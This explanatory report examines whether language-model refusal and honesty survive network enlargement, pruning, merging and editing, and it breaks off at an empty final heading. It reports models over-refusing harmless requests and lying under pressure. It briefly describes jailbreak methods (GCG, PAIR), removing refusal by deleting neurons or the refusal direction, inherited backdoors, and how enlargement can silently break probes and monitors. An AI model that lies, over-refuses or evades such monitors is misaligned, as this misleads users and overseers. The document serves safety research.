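# Do safety-relevant behaviours survive when trained networks are enlarged, pruned, merged or edited?

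## What is being changed, and which behaviours are at stake?

Developers often change a trained neural network instead of training a new one. They add layers, delete parts, average several networks, or rewrite a few weights. Large language models, the networks behind chatbots, undergo all of these changes. Most of these models have had safety training, which teaches them to decline requests for help with a fraud or a weapon. This report is about whether safety training survives these changes. The parent model is the network before the change, and the modified model is the network after it.

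### How a transformer works

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. To write, it picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats. Nearly all current models use a design called the transformer. The standard account is in Jurafsky and Martin's *Speech and Language Processing* (2025).

The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (512 in the original transformer). The vector then passes through a stack of layers, also called blocks, typically 12 to 96 or more. Each block has an attention part and a feed-forward part. The attention part lets a token draw on the tokens before it. It computes a "query" vector from the current token and compares it with a "key" vector from each earlier token and from the current one. It then turns the match scores into proportions that add up to one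 and uses them to take a weighted average of another set of vectors, the "values". A block runs several of these comparisons side by side, and each is called an attention head. The feed-forward part processes each token separately. It multiplies the token's vector by one matrix to get a longer vector, applies a simple function such as setting negative entries to zero, and multiplies by a second matrix to restore the original length. In pruning studies, "neurons" are the entries of the longer vector.

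Neither part overwrites the vector it receives. If *x* is a token's vector on its way into a block, the block computes

$$u = x + \text{Attention}(\text{norm}(x)), \qquad y = u + \text{FeedForward}(\text{norm}(u))$$

where "norm" rescales a vector to a standard range, attention also has access to the earlier tokens, and *y* goes on to the next block. This running sum is the residual stream: one vector per token, which each layer reads and adds to. Because every block takes in and puts out vectors of the same length, a developer can cut a block out or copy one in and the network will still run, though perhaps badly. And a block that adds zero changes nothing, which is the trick behind some ways of enlarging a network. After the last block, a final matrix converts the vector into probabilities for the next token.

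The numbers in these matrices are the model's weights. Its parameters are the weights plus a smaller set of added constants. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters.

### Where refusal comes from

Training sets the weights. A later draft of *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) divides training into four stages. Pretraining teaches the model to predict the next token in a vast body of text. Instruction tuning continues this next-token training on instructions paired with good responses, so that the model answers a question instead of continuing it. Preference alignment trains the model on pairs of responses, one marked as better. The last stage rewards it for correct answers to problems with checkable solutions, such as those in mathematics.

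Much of a model's refusal behaviour comes from preference alignment. In the textbook's example, someone asks how to embezzle money. One response declines and says embezzlement is a felony, while the other gives instructions, starting with fake expense reports. Training makes the refusal more likely and the instructions less likely. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Mask2Shield* (2026) lists two alternatives: Constitutional AI, in which an AI gives the feedback, and direct preference optimization, which doesn't use a separate model to score the answers.

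Safety training adjusts the same weights that encode grammar and chemistry rather than adding a separate refusal module, so a change made for an unrelated reason could disturb refusal. Commercial services may also put a filter outside the model. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) sent 15 plainly harmful biology requests to 19 models, and every refusal from Anthropic's models came back as a content-filter result. Pruning a model would not affect such a filter, so tests of modification need open-weight models whose refusals come from the weights themselves.

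### Four kinds of change

Enlargement adds width or layers to a trained network. Models with more parameters generally perform better, and enlarging an existing model reuses the computation that went into training it.

Pruning removes weights, neurons or whole layers to save the memory and energy that every parameter uses each time the model runs. Whole layers are convenient to remove because the shortened model needs no special software and each removed block saves the memory and computation it used (Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues, 2026, *What Breaks and What Comes Back*). A short training run called healing usually follows to repair the damage.

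Merging combines the weights of several models of the same shape, so that one network has the skills of several but needs only as much compute to run as one. The models are usually fine-tuned, meaning they have been trained further on a narrower set of data. The simplest method averages their weights. Another, which *LSSF* (2026) adapts to restore lost safety, adds and subtracts task vectors. A task vector is the weights of a fine-tuned model minus the weights of the model it started from. *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging* (2026) treats this difference as a complete record of what the model learned from fine-tuning, provided that the fine-tuning could change every weight.

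Targeted editing alters a small, chosen part of the network to try to correct one behaviour without changing the others. It can add refusal as well as remove it. *C-ΔΘ* (2026) edits weights to make models refuse particular categories of request, and treats an edit as usable only if the edited model refuses at most 10% of harmless requests.

### Counting refusals

The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that a model declines, and over-refusal is the share of harmless ones. *XSTest* (2023) tests for over-refusal with hand-written safe prompts that look dangerous. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) reproduces Llama-2's answer to a routine programming question, "How do I kill a Python process?", in which the model declines to harm "any living being, including a Python process".

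Refusal rate alone is misleading because it leaves out over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. Suppose a parent model declines 90 of 100 harmful requests and 10 of 100 harmless ones, and after pruning it declines 94 of the harmful and 88 of the harmless. Its refusal rate has risen by four points, but it now barely distinguishes between the two kinds of request. The refusal gap, which is refusal rate minus over-refusal rate, has fallen from 80 points to 6.

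A model can refuse most dangerous requests while refusing harmless ones almost as often. Weidener and colleagues wrote protein-design requests in matched sets that differed only in how dangerous the target was. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, refused 95.3% of the requests about dangerous targets and 91.5% of the benign ones, a gap of under four points. Grok 4.20 ranked seventh by refusal rate but had the widest gap, at 78.7 points. The requests about dangerous targets kept a legitimate research framing, so refusing them all isn't clearly right either. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) gives an example of a freshly safety-trained model, which refused 76.0% of the unsafe XSTest prompts and 9.2% of the safe ones, a gap of 66.8 points.

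Harmful compliance is the share of harmful requests that receive real help. It can't be calculated by subtracting the refusal rate from 100%, because some responses neither refuse nor help. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) scores 91,090 responses to harmful prompts twice, once for explicit refusal and once for unsafe content. The two scores conflict on 9,653 responses, about a tenth, and in 92% of those conflicts the response is safe but contains no recognisable refusal. This matters for modified models because a badly pruned network may answer a request for a bomb recipe with gibberish, which is neither a refusal nor help.

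Al Hasan and Biswas measured over-refusal and harmful compliance together in 21 open-weight models and found almost no correlation between them (r = −0.032). With only 21 models that rules out a strong link, not a weak one. The spread is still striking:

| Model | Over-refusal | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
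| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Airavata refuses two harmless requests in five and still helps with more than one harmful request in ten.

Harmful compliance is also harder to measure than over-refusal. Al Hasan and Biswas had two other language models grade the responses. The graders' over-refusal rates had a correlation of 0.990, but their harmful-compliance rates had a correlation of only 0.356. For Llama-3.1-8B, the two harmful-compliance rates were 0.11% and 1.12%. The same grader should therefore score a parent model and its modified version, and a shift of about one percentage point is weak evidence of a real change. Grading is difficult partly because some models hedge and then help anyway, as Weidener and colleagues saw in nine of 18 leading models. Counting refusals by matching phrases can also go wrong. Dhoka and colleagues searched for 27 stock phrases near the start of each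 response, but their counter at first missed refusals with a curly apostrophe, which Llama-3.2 uses.

### Honesty, truthfulness and dispositions

Truthfulness is saying what is true, and honesty is saying what one believes. For a language model, "belief" needs a working definition. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, elicit it by asking the model for its view, then pressure the model to lie and check whether it contradicts itself. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) describes the kinds of pressure. For instance, one set of prompts gives the model facts in private and encourages it to tell the user something else.

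Among the models that Ren and colleagues tested, larger ones had more accurate beliefs but were no more honest. This difference between accuracy and honesty matters for pruning. A network that loses a fact will give the wrong answer with or without pressure to lie, so it has become less truthful without becoming less honest. A test that only marks answers right or wrong can't distinguish lost knowledge from lying.

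Refusal and honesty are dispositions, meaning stable trained tendencies to act in a certain way, which may show only in some situations. Most of the leading models in the study by Ren and colleagues did well on ordinary truthfulness tests but lied readily under pressure, a tendency those tests missed. It is partly unsettled how stable such tendencies are. Al Hasan and Biswas argue that refusal habits persist from one generation of a model family to the next, and the evidence is decent for harmful compliance but thinner for over-refusal. In a test built around hate speech, Llama-2-7B refused 6.62% of harmless prompts and Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.61%, but Llama-3-8B, released between them, refused 17.08%.

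### Three meanings of "survive"

A behaviour can survive a change in the sense that, immediately afterwards, the modified model responds to a prompt as its parent would. For some ways of enlarging a network, this has been proved for every possible prompt, so the enlarged model keeps the parent's faults as well as its refusals. Pruning and merging generally offer no such guarantee, so researchers have to test whether the behaviour survived.

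A modified model that matches its parent exactly at first may refuse much less after further training. Developers usually train a model further after changing it, either to restore performance lost in pruning or to make use of an enlarged model's new capacity. *Mask2Shield* notes that fine-tuning on seemingly harmless data may weaken safety, and *LSSF* notes that fine-tuning can elicit harmful answers even from models with strong initial safety.

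Adversarial prompts, or jailbreaks, manipulate the input and leave the weights unchanged. Greedy Coordinate Gradient searches for a string of text that makes a model comply when appended to a harmful request. PAIR has a second language model repeatedly rewrite the request based on the target's replies. A modified model could refuse every blunt request that its parent refused and still be easier to jailbreak, so good results in one of the three senses don't imply good results in another. The modification can also be the attack itself, and *Mask2Shield* addresses an attacker who has the weights and deletes selected neurons to remove refusal.

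### Early evidence from image classifiers

The worry that a network can keep its average score and still lose something important predates chatbots. For *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019), Hooker, Courville and colleagues trained 30 networks at each of several levels of pruning to label photographs from ImageNet, which has a thousand classes. With half the weights removed, average accuracy fell only from 76.68% to 75.87%, but accuracy in 170 classes changed by significantly more or less than the average (at the 5% level). At 90% pruning, the count reached 637 while average accuracy was still 72.60%. The test would flag about 50 classes by chance, so the 68 flagged at 30% pruning mean little, but 637 is far more than chance would produce. Quantization, which stores each weight at lower numerical precision, did less harm, with 119 to 144 classes affected in the 8-bit versions.

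The team gave the name Pruning Identified Exemplars to images that the pruned networks usually labelled differently from the unpruned ones. At 90% pruning, about a tenth of the test images fit this description. These images were already hard for the unpruned networks, which labelled only 39.81% of them correctly. Human raters found the official label wrong or inadequate for 20.05% of them, against 8.90% of other images, so some of the apparent damage from pruning was on images that had no good answer.

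A year later Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020), in *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, asked whether pruning harmed some groups of people more than others. Their networks sorted photographs of celebrities into blond and not blond. Blond men made up 0.85% of the training images and blond women 14%. Pruning affected men and women unevenly, but it did not always harm the rarer group more. At 95% pruning, overall accuracy fell only from 94.73% to 93.39%, but the rate at which the networks wrongly called someone blond rose by a relative 49.54% for men and 6.32% for women. The men's rate started at 0.93%, so the absolute rise was about half a percentage point, against roughly a quarter of a point for women. The rate at which the networks failed to recognise blond people rose more for women, by a relative 40.30% against 8.41% for men, although the unpruned networks had already missed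 62.65% of the blond men.

These networks were pruned gradually during training, whereas language models are usually pruned after training, and recognising hair colour is very different from refusing a request. Pruning did also have uneven effects in language models. When Dhoka and colleagues removed two of the 16 blocks from a small Llama model, it kept 43% of its score for following instructions but none of its score for calling software tools.

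## If a network is enlarged without changing its outputs, is its safety unchanged?

Yes, its safety is unchanged at the moment of enlargement if the outputs match on every input. Tests measure refusal and honesty as patterns in what a model writes, and two networks that give the same probabilities to the same text will write the same things. However, several popular ways of enlarging a network match the original's outputs only approximately. Safety tools that read a model's internal state, rather than its text, can also stop working even when the outputs match exactly.

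Chen, Goodfellow and Shlens (2015), in *Net2Net*, introduced the idea to speed up work on image classifiers, by starting a larger network from what a smaller one had already learned. They required the larger network *g*, with weights θ′, to compute the same function as the parent *f*, with weights θ:

$$f(x;\theta) = g(x;\theta') \quad \text{for every input } x$$

Function-preserving growth enlarges a network while keeping its output the same for every input. This is useful for safety because a proof that the outputs match covers even prompts that nobody has thought of. A network that has only been shown to match the original on a thousand benchmark questions could still respond differently to a prompt that matters for safety.

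### Adding width

The simplest case is one extra neuron. Take a tiny parent with two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\, 2x_1 - x_2), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\, x_1 + 3x_2), \qquad y = 5h_1 + 4h_2$$

For the input (3, 1), the hidden neurons have values 5 and 6, and the output is 25 + 24 = 49. Suppose we add a third neuron, *h*₃, with the same incoming weights as *h*₂, and split *h*₂'s outgoing weight of 4 into 2 and 2. The new neuron also has value 6, so the output is 25 + 12 + 12 = 49. The output stays the same for every input because *h*₃ always equals *h*₂, so 2*h*₂ + 2*h*₃ = 4*h*₂. If we replace a neuron with *k* copies, we divide each outgoing weight by *k*.

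An even simpler option is to give the new neuron any incoming weights and an outgoing weight of zero. *Composable Function-Preserving Expansions for Transformer Architectures* (Gesmundo and Maile, 2023) builds on this trick and proves that six kinds of enlargement leave a transformer's outputs exactly unchanged. These increase the feed-forward part's inner width, the number of attention heads, two dimensions inside each head, the width of the residual stream and the number of layers. Some cases need a correction as well as zeros. Attention divides its match scores by the square root of the query dimension, so enlarging the queries and keys would shrink every score. Multiplying the old key weights by the square root of (new dimension ÷ old dimension) cancels this.

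Widening the residual stream is harder than widening one layer, because every block reads it and adds to it. Samragh, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Smart*, do it with a method called HyperCloning. In the twofold version, each state *h* becomes (*h*, *h*), the same list of numbers written twice, and each hidden weight matrix *W* becomes four half-strength copies of itself:

$$\begin{pmatrix} W/2 & W/2 \\ W/2 & W/2 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} h \\ h \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} Wh \\ Wh \end{pmatrix}$$

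Each layer therefore takes in and outputs a doubled vector. The last matrix, which produces the scores for the next token, becomes (*W*/2, *W*/2), so its scores match the parent's. Samragh and colleagues used the method to grow three open models, including OPT-350M, which they enlarged to 1.3 billion parameters. *Outgrowing the Curse of Multilinguality* (2025) uses it to enlarge a model from 180 million parameters to 572 million before teaching it new languages.

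Not every method for enlarging a network tries to preserve its outputs exactly. Gesmundo and Maile point to one that learns a mapping from small weights to large ones without requiring the function to stay the same. This section's argument gives no assurance that a model enlarged that way will remain as safe as the original.

### Adding layers

A transformer block adds its output to the vector it receives, so a new block changes nothing if it adds zero. This happens when the last matrix in its attention part and the last matrix in its feed-forward part are both zero, along with any added constants. The block's other weights can take any value, and developers often copy them from a neighbouring block. The block can still learn, because the zeroed matrices receive nonzero inputs, which allow the first training step to move them away from zero. The blocks added to Llama 2 to make LLaMA Pro started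 this way.

*LEMON* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2023) gives a second method that avoids zero weights. The new block contains pairs of identical neurons, and the two neurons in each pair have opposite outgoing weights, so their contributions cancel.

Before the residual stream became standard, Chen and colleagues inserted a layer whose matrix was the identity, which returns its input. This works with ReLU, the function that sets negative numbers to zero, because applying it twice has the same effect as applying it once. It fails with some other functions, such as the logistic sigmoid. Copying a working block and leaving its output switched on, as in SOLAR, changes the network's outputs.

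### Turning one feed-forward part into many experts

A mixture of experts replaces a feed-forward part of an ordinary, or dense, model with several such parts, called experts, and adds a small router that sends each token to only a few of them. The parameter count rises steeply, but the computation per token rises much less. Developers call converting a dense model in this way "upcycling". In *Sparse Upcycling*, Komatsuzaki, Lee-Thorp and colleagues (2022) copied the dense model's feed-forward part into every expert and gave the router random weights. Putting 32 experts in half of the layers enlarged a language model from 248 million parameters to 2 billion.

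Write *F* for the parent's feed-forward part, *S* for the set of experts that the router picks for a token, and *p*ᵢ for the weight it puts on expert *i*. All the experts are copies of *F*, so

$$\sum_{i \in S} p_i\, E_i(x) = \Big(\sum_{i \in S} p_i\Big) F(x)$$

The layer reproduces its parent exactly when the weights on the chosen experts sum to 1. It does not matter which experts the router picks or how it divides the weight among them, so even a random router leaves the output unchanged.

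Whether the weights sum to 1 depends on when the router applies softmax, the function that turns its scores for the experts into positive weights that add up to 1. If the router first picks the top few experts and then applies softmax to their scores, their weights sum to 1. If it applies softmax to all the experts and then discards most of them, the remaining weights sum to less than 1. For example, if it keeps two of eight experts with roughly equal weights, the sum is about a quarter, so the feed-forward part contributes about a quarter of what it should. *Upcycling Large Language Models into Mixture of Experts* (He, Khattar and colleagues, 2024) describes and compares the two orders.

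To correct the mismatch, Komatsuzaki and colleagues rescaled the chosen weights to sum to 1, so weights of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 become 0.5, 0.33 and 0.17. But in much of their design, the experts choose which tokens to process. A token that no expert picks gets no feed-forward output, so the match is exact only for tokens that at least one expert picks.

Matching the parent's outputs exactly can conflict with getting the best quality after training. Rescaling left the language model of Komatsuzaki and colleagues slightly worse on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks (78.8 against 79.3), so they dropped it for language. In experiments by He and colleagues, applying softmax first consistently gave better results, even though this order breaks the match with the parent. They then enlarged the experts' weights to make up for the lost strength. A developer who follows the published advice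 on quality may well start from an approximate copy of the parent.

He et al. also describe a version with smaller experts. They cut the feed-forward part into eight slices and copy each slice eight times, which makes 64 experts. The parent's output is the sum of the eight slices, so they set the router's starting weights to make it pick exactly one copy of each. When the router applies softmax before choosing experts, each chosen expert has a weight of about 1/64. The activation function in their main model squares its positive inputs, so multiplying both of an expert's matrices by 4 scales its output by 4² × 4 = 64, which offsets the small weight.

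But the correction assumes that all 64 weights are equal. The router picks the experts with the highest weights, so the true figure is 1/64 or a little more, and the output is slightly too large. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), which describes widely used training software, states that the same design, also with softmax first, gives the dense model's output at the start of training. That is a good approximation when the router's starting weights are small, but it isn't the proof that a safety argument would need.

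### Same probabilities, same refusals

Suppose the growth is exact. A model writes one token at a time, so the probability that it answers a prompt *q* with a response of *n* tokens is a product:

$$P(r_1 \ldots r_n \mid q) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(r_t \mid q, r_1 \ldots r_{t-1})$$

The probability that a language model gives a particular response to a prompt is the product of the probabilities it assigns to each token in turn. If the enlarged network gives the same output as its parent on every input, these probabilities are the same, so both models are equally likely to give any response to any prompt. They therefore refuse, over-refuse and comply with harmful requests at the same rates, and they give in equally often when someone pressures them to lie.

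Decoding, the procedure that turns probabilities into text, also has to stay the same. If it always takes the most probable token, the two models produce identical responses. If it draws tokens at random, any given response has the same probability under both models, though individual runs can differ by chance, as two runs of the parent would. Changing the randomness setting or the hidden instruction placed before the user's message can change refusals in any model, so a developer who changes either one along with the network is no longer guaranteed that the enlarged model will behave like its parent.

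The enlarged model also keeps all the parent's faults. A string of text that jailbreaks the parent will jailbreak the enlarged model. If someone has secretly trained the parent to misbehave when it meets a certain phrase, the enlarged model will do the same, and a developer who doesn't know about the phrase will copy this behaviour without noticing. Results from safety tests on the parent apply in full to the enlarged model, but any faults those tests missed are also present. The extra parameters have no effect on the model's behaviour at first, but they can start to affect it as soon as training resumes.

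### Where the match fails

Normalisation is the commonest technical obstacle. Many language models use RMSNorm, which divides a vector by the root of its mean square and then multiplies each entry by a learned gain *g*ᵢ. Call the parent's width *D*, its mean square *m*, and the small constant that prevents division by zero ε:

$$\text{RMSNorm}(x)_i = \frac{g_i\, x_i}{\sqrt{m + \varepsilon}}, \qquad m = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{j=1}^{D} x_j^2$$

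Padding the state with zeros to widen it from *D* to *D*′ leaves the sum of squares unchanged, but the formula now divides that sum by *D*′ instead of *D*, so the mean square falls from *m* to (*D*/*D*′)*m*. The normalisation divides each entry by the root of this smaller number, so every entry comes out too large. Widening from 512 to 768 makes entries √1.5 times their correct size, or about 22% too large, at every normalisation in the network.

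The repair is to set η = √(*D*/*D*′), multiply each old gain by η and multiply ε by η²:

$$\frac{\eta\, g_i\, x_i}{\sqrt{\eta^2 m + \eta^2 \varepsilon}} = \frac{g_i\, x_i}{\sqrt{m + \varepsilon}}$$

Wang, Su and colleagues prove this version. Gesmundo and Maile correct the gain in the same way but leave ε out of their definition, so their proof covers a slightly simpler layer than the usual one. Forgetting to rescale ε normally causes only a tiny error. When a layer is widened from 512 to 768 with ε at 0.00001, the error is under three parts in a million if the mean square is 1, but about 0.6% if the mean square is only 0.0004. HyperCloning doesn't need the correction, because (*h*, *h*) has the same mean square as *h*.

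Simply copying the state doesn't work when the new width isn't a whole multiple of the old one, as when going from 512 to 768. Copying the whole state once and then half of it again would change the mean square by an amount that depends on the input, so no fixed gain can undo the change. Padding with zeros works for RMSNorm but not for the older LayerNorm, which also subtracts the average of the entries, because the zeros shift that average.

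LEMON pads the vector with its own average. This leaves the average unchanged, so the padded entries become zero when the layer subtracts it, and the same factor η corrects the scale. The method works for transformers that normalise a vector before each part of a block. For the older design, which normalises after each addition, LEMON is exact only when the new width is a whole multiple of the old one.

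Some developers also deliberately break the match by adding noise. Two identical neurons with equal outgoing weights receive identical corrections at every training step, so they stay identical and the extra one adds nothing. Chen and colleagues recommend adding a little noise to the copies unless the training already includes some randomness, and they accept that the larger network then only approximates the parent. In *Beyond Sunk Costs*, Wang, Ding and colleagues (2026) grow a mixture-of-experts model to 70 billion parameters by duplicating layers and experts, and they add noise to the copied experts with a standard deviation 1% of that of the original weights. In a smaller trial, the model with noisy copies was about one percentage point more accurate after further training than the model with exact copies.

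LEMON makes copies diverge without noise by splitting the outgoing weight unequally. In the worked example, the weight of 4 would become 3 and 1 instead of 2 and 2. The output is still exactly 4*h*₂, but the corrections to the two neurons' incoming weights differ by a factor of three, so the neurons drift apart. HyperCloning has a variant that adds noise to one half of the matrix, making it *W*/2 plus the noise, and subtracts the same noise from the other half. The noise cancels because the two halves of the state are equal. Samragh and colleagues saw little benefit from this variant, because in most layers their exact copies diverged during training anyway. A developer who wants an exact start can have one with little disadvantage.

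The last source of error is rounding, because the proofs assume real numbers and computers store numbers to a limited precision. Halving a weight is exact in binary arithmetic, unless the weight is already near the smallest number the format can hold. Dividing by three or multiplying by √(2/3) can introduce rounding error, and a wider matrix may add up its products in a different order and round them differently. A block that outputs zero avoids this error, since adding zero to a number leaves it unchanged.

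If enlarging a network slightly changes its outputs, refusals are at risk mainly on borderline prompts, where declining and answering were nearly tied. Suppose growth shifts the raw score for each possible next token, before the final softmax, by at most δ. The logarithm of any token's probability then shifts by at most 2δ, so with δ = 0.01, no next-token probability changes by more than about 2% of its value. A decoder that always takes the top token can change its choice only where the best two scores were already within 2δ of each other. Rounding is therefore unlikely to change the parent's firm refusal of a plainly harmful request. On a borderline prompt, however, a single different token early in the response can lead to a completely different answer, and a benchmark average would hardly show the change.

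### Monitors built on the parent's internal state

Enlarging a network can break some safety tools even when every output stays the same, because those tools are built for one particular network's internal state. One is a probe, a simple classifier that uses the state to detect a property, such as whether a request is harmful. Another is a steering vector, a list of numbers that a developer adds to the state to push behaviour one way, for example towards refusing.

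Take a probe that computes the score *w* · *h*, where *w* is its list of weights, and suppose HyperCloning has turned *h* into (*h*, *h*). The old probe is now half the length of the state. The replacement is (*w*/2, *w*/2):

$$\left(\tfrac{w}{2}, \tfrac{w}{2}\right) \cdot (h, h) = \tfrac{1}{2}\, w \cdot h + \tfrac{1}{2}\, w \cdot h = w \cdot h$$

The score is the same on every input, so the alarm threshold can stay where it was. A probe that reads only the first half, with weights (*w*, 0), would also give the same score at first, but the even split is better if the network will be trained further. If training disturbs the two halves by independent random amounts of equal size, the even split averages the disturbances, and the variance of the resulting error in the score is half that of a probe that reads one half.

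A steering vector is copied at full strength into both halves of the larger network's state. If the developer used to add *v* to the parent's state *h*, the matching state in the larger network is (*h* + *v*, *h* + *v*), so the new vector is (*v*, *v*). Halving it, as with the probe, would halve the strength of the steering. The match holds for steered states as well as ordinary ones because the cloned layers reproduce the parent's computation for any *h*.

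The refusal direction is a direction in the internal state along which refused and answered requests differ, and deleting it from the state is a known way to stop a model refusing. If *r* is this direction, scaled to length 1, deletion replaces the state *h* with *h* − (*r* · *h*)*r*. In the doubled network the direction is (*r*, *r*)/√2, where dividing by √2 brings the length back to 1. Deleting it removes (*r* · *h*)*r* from each half of the state, as in the parent. An attack that works on the parent's internals therefore has an exact equivalent for the larger network.

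The other kinds of growth have simpler rules:

| Kind of growth | State *h* becomes | Probe *w* becomes | Steering vector *v* becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the state | (*h*, *h*) | (*w*/2, *w*/2) | (*v*, *v*) |
| Padding the state with zeros | (*h*, 0) | (*w*, 0) | (*v*, 0) |
| Inserting blocks that output zero | *h*, at a later layer | *w*, at that later layer | *v*, at that later layer |
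| Copying the feed-forward part into experts, with weights that sum to 1 | *h* | *w* | *v* |

In practice, inserting blocks is the change most likely to break a probe unnoticed. A probe whose length doesn't match the state's will normally crash, and someone will fix it. But inserting blocks doesn't change the state's length, so a probe that still points at the old layer number keeps producing scores. LEMON puts each new block right after the block it comes from, so if a six-block parent is enlarged to twelve blocks, the state after block 6 of the larger model is the one the parent had after block 3. A probe built for the parent's final block would then be reading a state from the middle of the computation.

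Monitors that measure distance have a similar problem. Duplicating every entry of each state multiplies the distance between any two states by √2. A detector that raises an alarm when a state is unusually far from normal would go off too often until someone raised its threshold by 41%. Measures based only on the angle between two states don't change.

These rules are algebra and hold only while the growth is exact. Once training resumes they become guesses, and the probes need testing again.

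### Has anyone measured refusal before and after?

A non-exhaustive literature search found no study that measured refusal immediately before and after function-preserving growth. Among the methods papers, Chen and colleagues and Wang, Su and colleagues report the accuracy of image classifiers. Wang, Su and colleagues also report results for a language model that fills in missing words. Samragh and colleagues report average accuracy over ten language tasks, and He and colleagues report validation loss (the prediction error on text held out of training) and scores on a test of general knowledge. Most of the parent models in these papers had no safety training, so they had little refusal behaviour to lose.

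The closest study to this question is *UpSafe°C* (2025), which copies feed-forward layers into "safety experts" and lets the operator adjust how cautious the model is. Because it enlarges the model in order to change its safety behaviour, it can't show whether enlargement alone preserves that behaviour. The paper also reports that its over-refusal results could be better.

For exact growth, the missing experiment matters little, because the proof already shows that the outputs are unchanged. Running both models once on the same prompts and comparing their raw scores is enough to check that the software implements the method correctly. Gesmundo and Maile published tests of this kind with their code.

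The gap is more serious for approximate growth. Komatsuzaki and colleagues found that quality dropped as soon as they converted a model, and in their image models the drop was larger with more experts and when they converted the earliest layers. Wang, Ding and colleagues saw only small changes in accuracy right after adding noisy copies of experts, and sometimes a slight gain. Neither result is much evidence about refusal. In the pruned image classifiers, a steady average hid large changes in particular classes, and refusals of borderline requests could likewise shift without changing an accuracy score.

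## Does safety last when the enlarged network is trained further?

Safety is not guaranteed to last when an enlarged network is trained further. The proof that the enlarged network refuses whatever the original refused applies only until the first training step. Harmless further training often weakens refusal in models that have kept their original size. A non-exhaustive search found no experiment that tested whether enlarging a model first increases or reduces this weakening.

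Developers nearly always train an enlarged network further, because exact growth gives it more room to learn but no new ability, and makes it take more resources to run. In *Nexusformer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a 240-million-parameter model on 100 billion tokens, enlarged it without changing its outputs, and then trained each larger version on about 30 billion more. The average score on five reasoning tests rose from 43.73 for the original to 46.35 for a 380-million-parameter version, and the whole gain appeared during the further training.

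### Same outputs, different training

Training adjusts each weight according to how strongly it affects the output. Two networks can compute the same function with different weights, so the same training example can change them in different ways.

The tiny network from the previous section shows this. It outputs 49 for the input (3, 1). Suppose the correct answer is slightly higher. Plain gradient descent, the basic training method, moves each weight *w*ᵢ in proportion to its effect on the output *y*, so a small step raises the output by approximately

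$$\Delta y \approx c \sum_i \left(\frac{\partial y}{\partial w_i}\right)^2$$

where *c* depends on the step size and the error. The sum is different for the parent and two exact enlargements of it:

| Network | Output before the step | Sum of squared effects |
|---|---|---|
| Parent | 49 | 471 |
| *h*₂ copied, its outgoing weight split into 2 and 2 | 49 | 427 |
| New neuron with incoming weights (1, 1) and outgoing weight 0 | 49 | 487 |

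All three networks give the same output for every input before the training step, but their outputs differ after it. We can't tell from the arithmetic whether such differences fade or grow over thousands of steps.

Unlu (2026), in *Preservation Is Not Enough for Width Growth*, looked at this on a very small scale. The parent network had 8.5 million parameters and was trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories. Unlu doubled its width in several ways. One enlarged network held two copies of the parent's state, much as in HyperCloning. Another held the parent in one half and left the other half dormant. Unlu then trained the enlarged networks for 16 or 128 steps and compared their average prediction loss during that training. Some runs used a fixed data order, while others shuffled the data and applied dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training.

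The copied network had a lower loss than the half-dormant one in all six 16-step comparisons, and in all three 128-step comparisons that included randomness. Without randomness, the half-dormant network had the lower loss in all three 128-step comparisons, by 0.031 in one case and under 0.005 in the other two, on a loss of roughly 2.5 to 2.8. Unlu also checked whether a measurement that takes little compute could pick the best candidate. Choosing the one whose output probabilities were closest to the parent's before training worked in seven of 12 settings. Measuring the same closeness during a short stretch of training worked in ten.

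These are small differences from single runs on a toy model, and Unlu didn't separate the effects of shuffling and dropout. The result still counts against choosing a starting point only by how well it matches the parent. If prediction loss can depend on the method of growth, refusal might too, but that is an inference, because a model trained only on simple stories has no refusal behaviour to measure.

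### When growth goes wrong unnoticed

Shravan (2026), in *Reversible Foundations*, describes growing a dense 1.78-billion-parameter model into mixtures of experts with 5 billion, 9 billion and finally 120 billion parameters, each on a single machine with eight graphics processors. Several steps failed without an error message.

The worst failure came in an early attempt to build the 120-billion-parameter model. The conversion program saved the weights under the smaller model's names, some of which differed in the larger model. The loading software skipped the weights it couldn't match, left random numbers in their place and reported success. The file size and parameter count were correct, and training ran. The only sign of the error was a first-step loss of about 2.95, compared with about 2.55 for a correct load. Shravan fixed the problem before release by making the software stop if any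 weight lacked a match. Until then, any assurance based on exact growth would have been invalid, because the proof didn't apply to the network in memory.

Another failure changed the mix of training data. Shravan intended 8% of every batch to come from a protected pool, which included Indian-language text and worked reasoning, but a hard-coded number raised the share to about 57% for roughly 23,000 steps. The exact figures come from session notes rather than complete logs. The model showed no visible harm. Developers who mix safety examples into further training to preserve refusal rely on the same kind of setting, and an error in the opposite direction could remove most of those examples while the loss continued to fall.

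The added capacity can also go unused. The 120-billion-parameter model has 460 experts, made by copying and altering each of 20 earlier experts 23 times. In a trial that made the copies differently, the router favoured one copy of each earlier expert, and the number of unused experts rose from 27 to 168 within a few hundred steps. Adding some randomness to the router's early choices prevented this.

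Shravan judged the models by their loss and reported no benchmark scores or safety tests. The account is good evidence that a grown network can be broken while appearing to work, but it provides no evidence about what happened to refusal.

### Ordinary training weakens refusal

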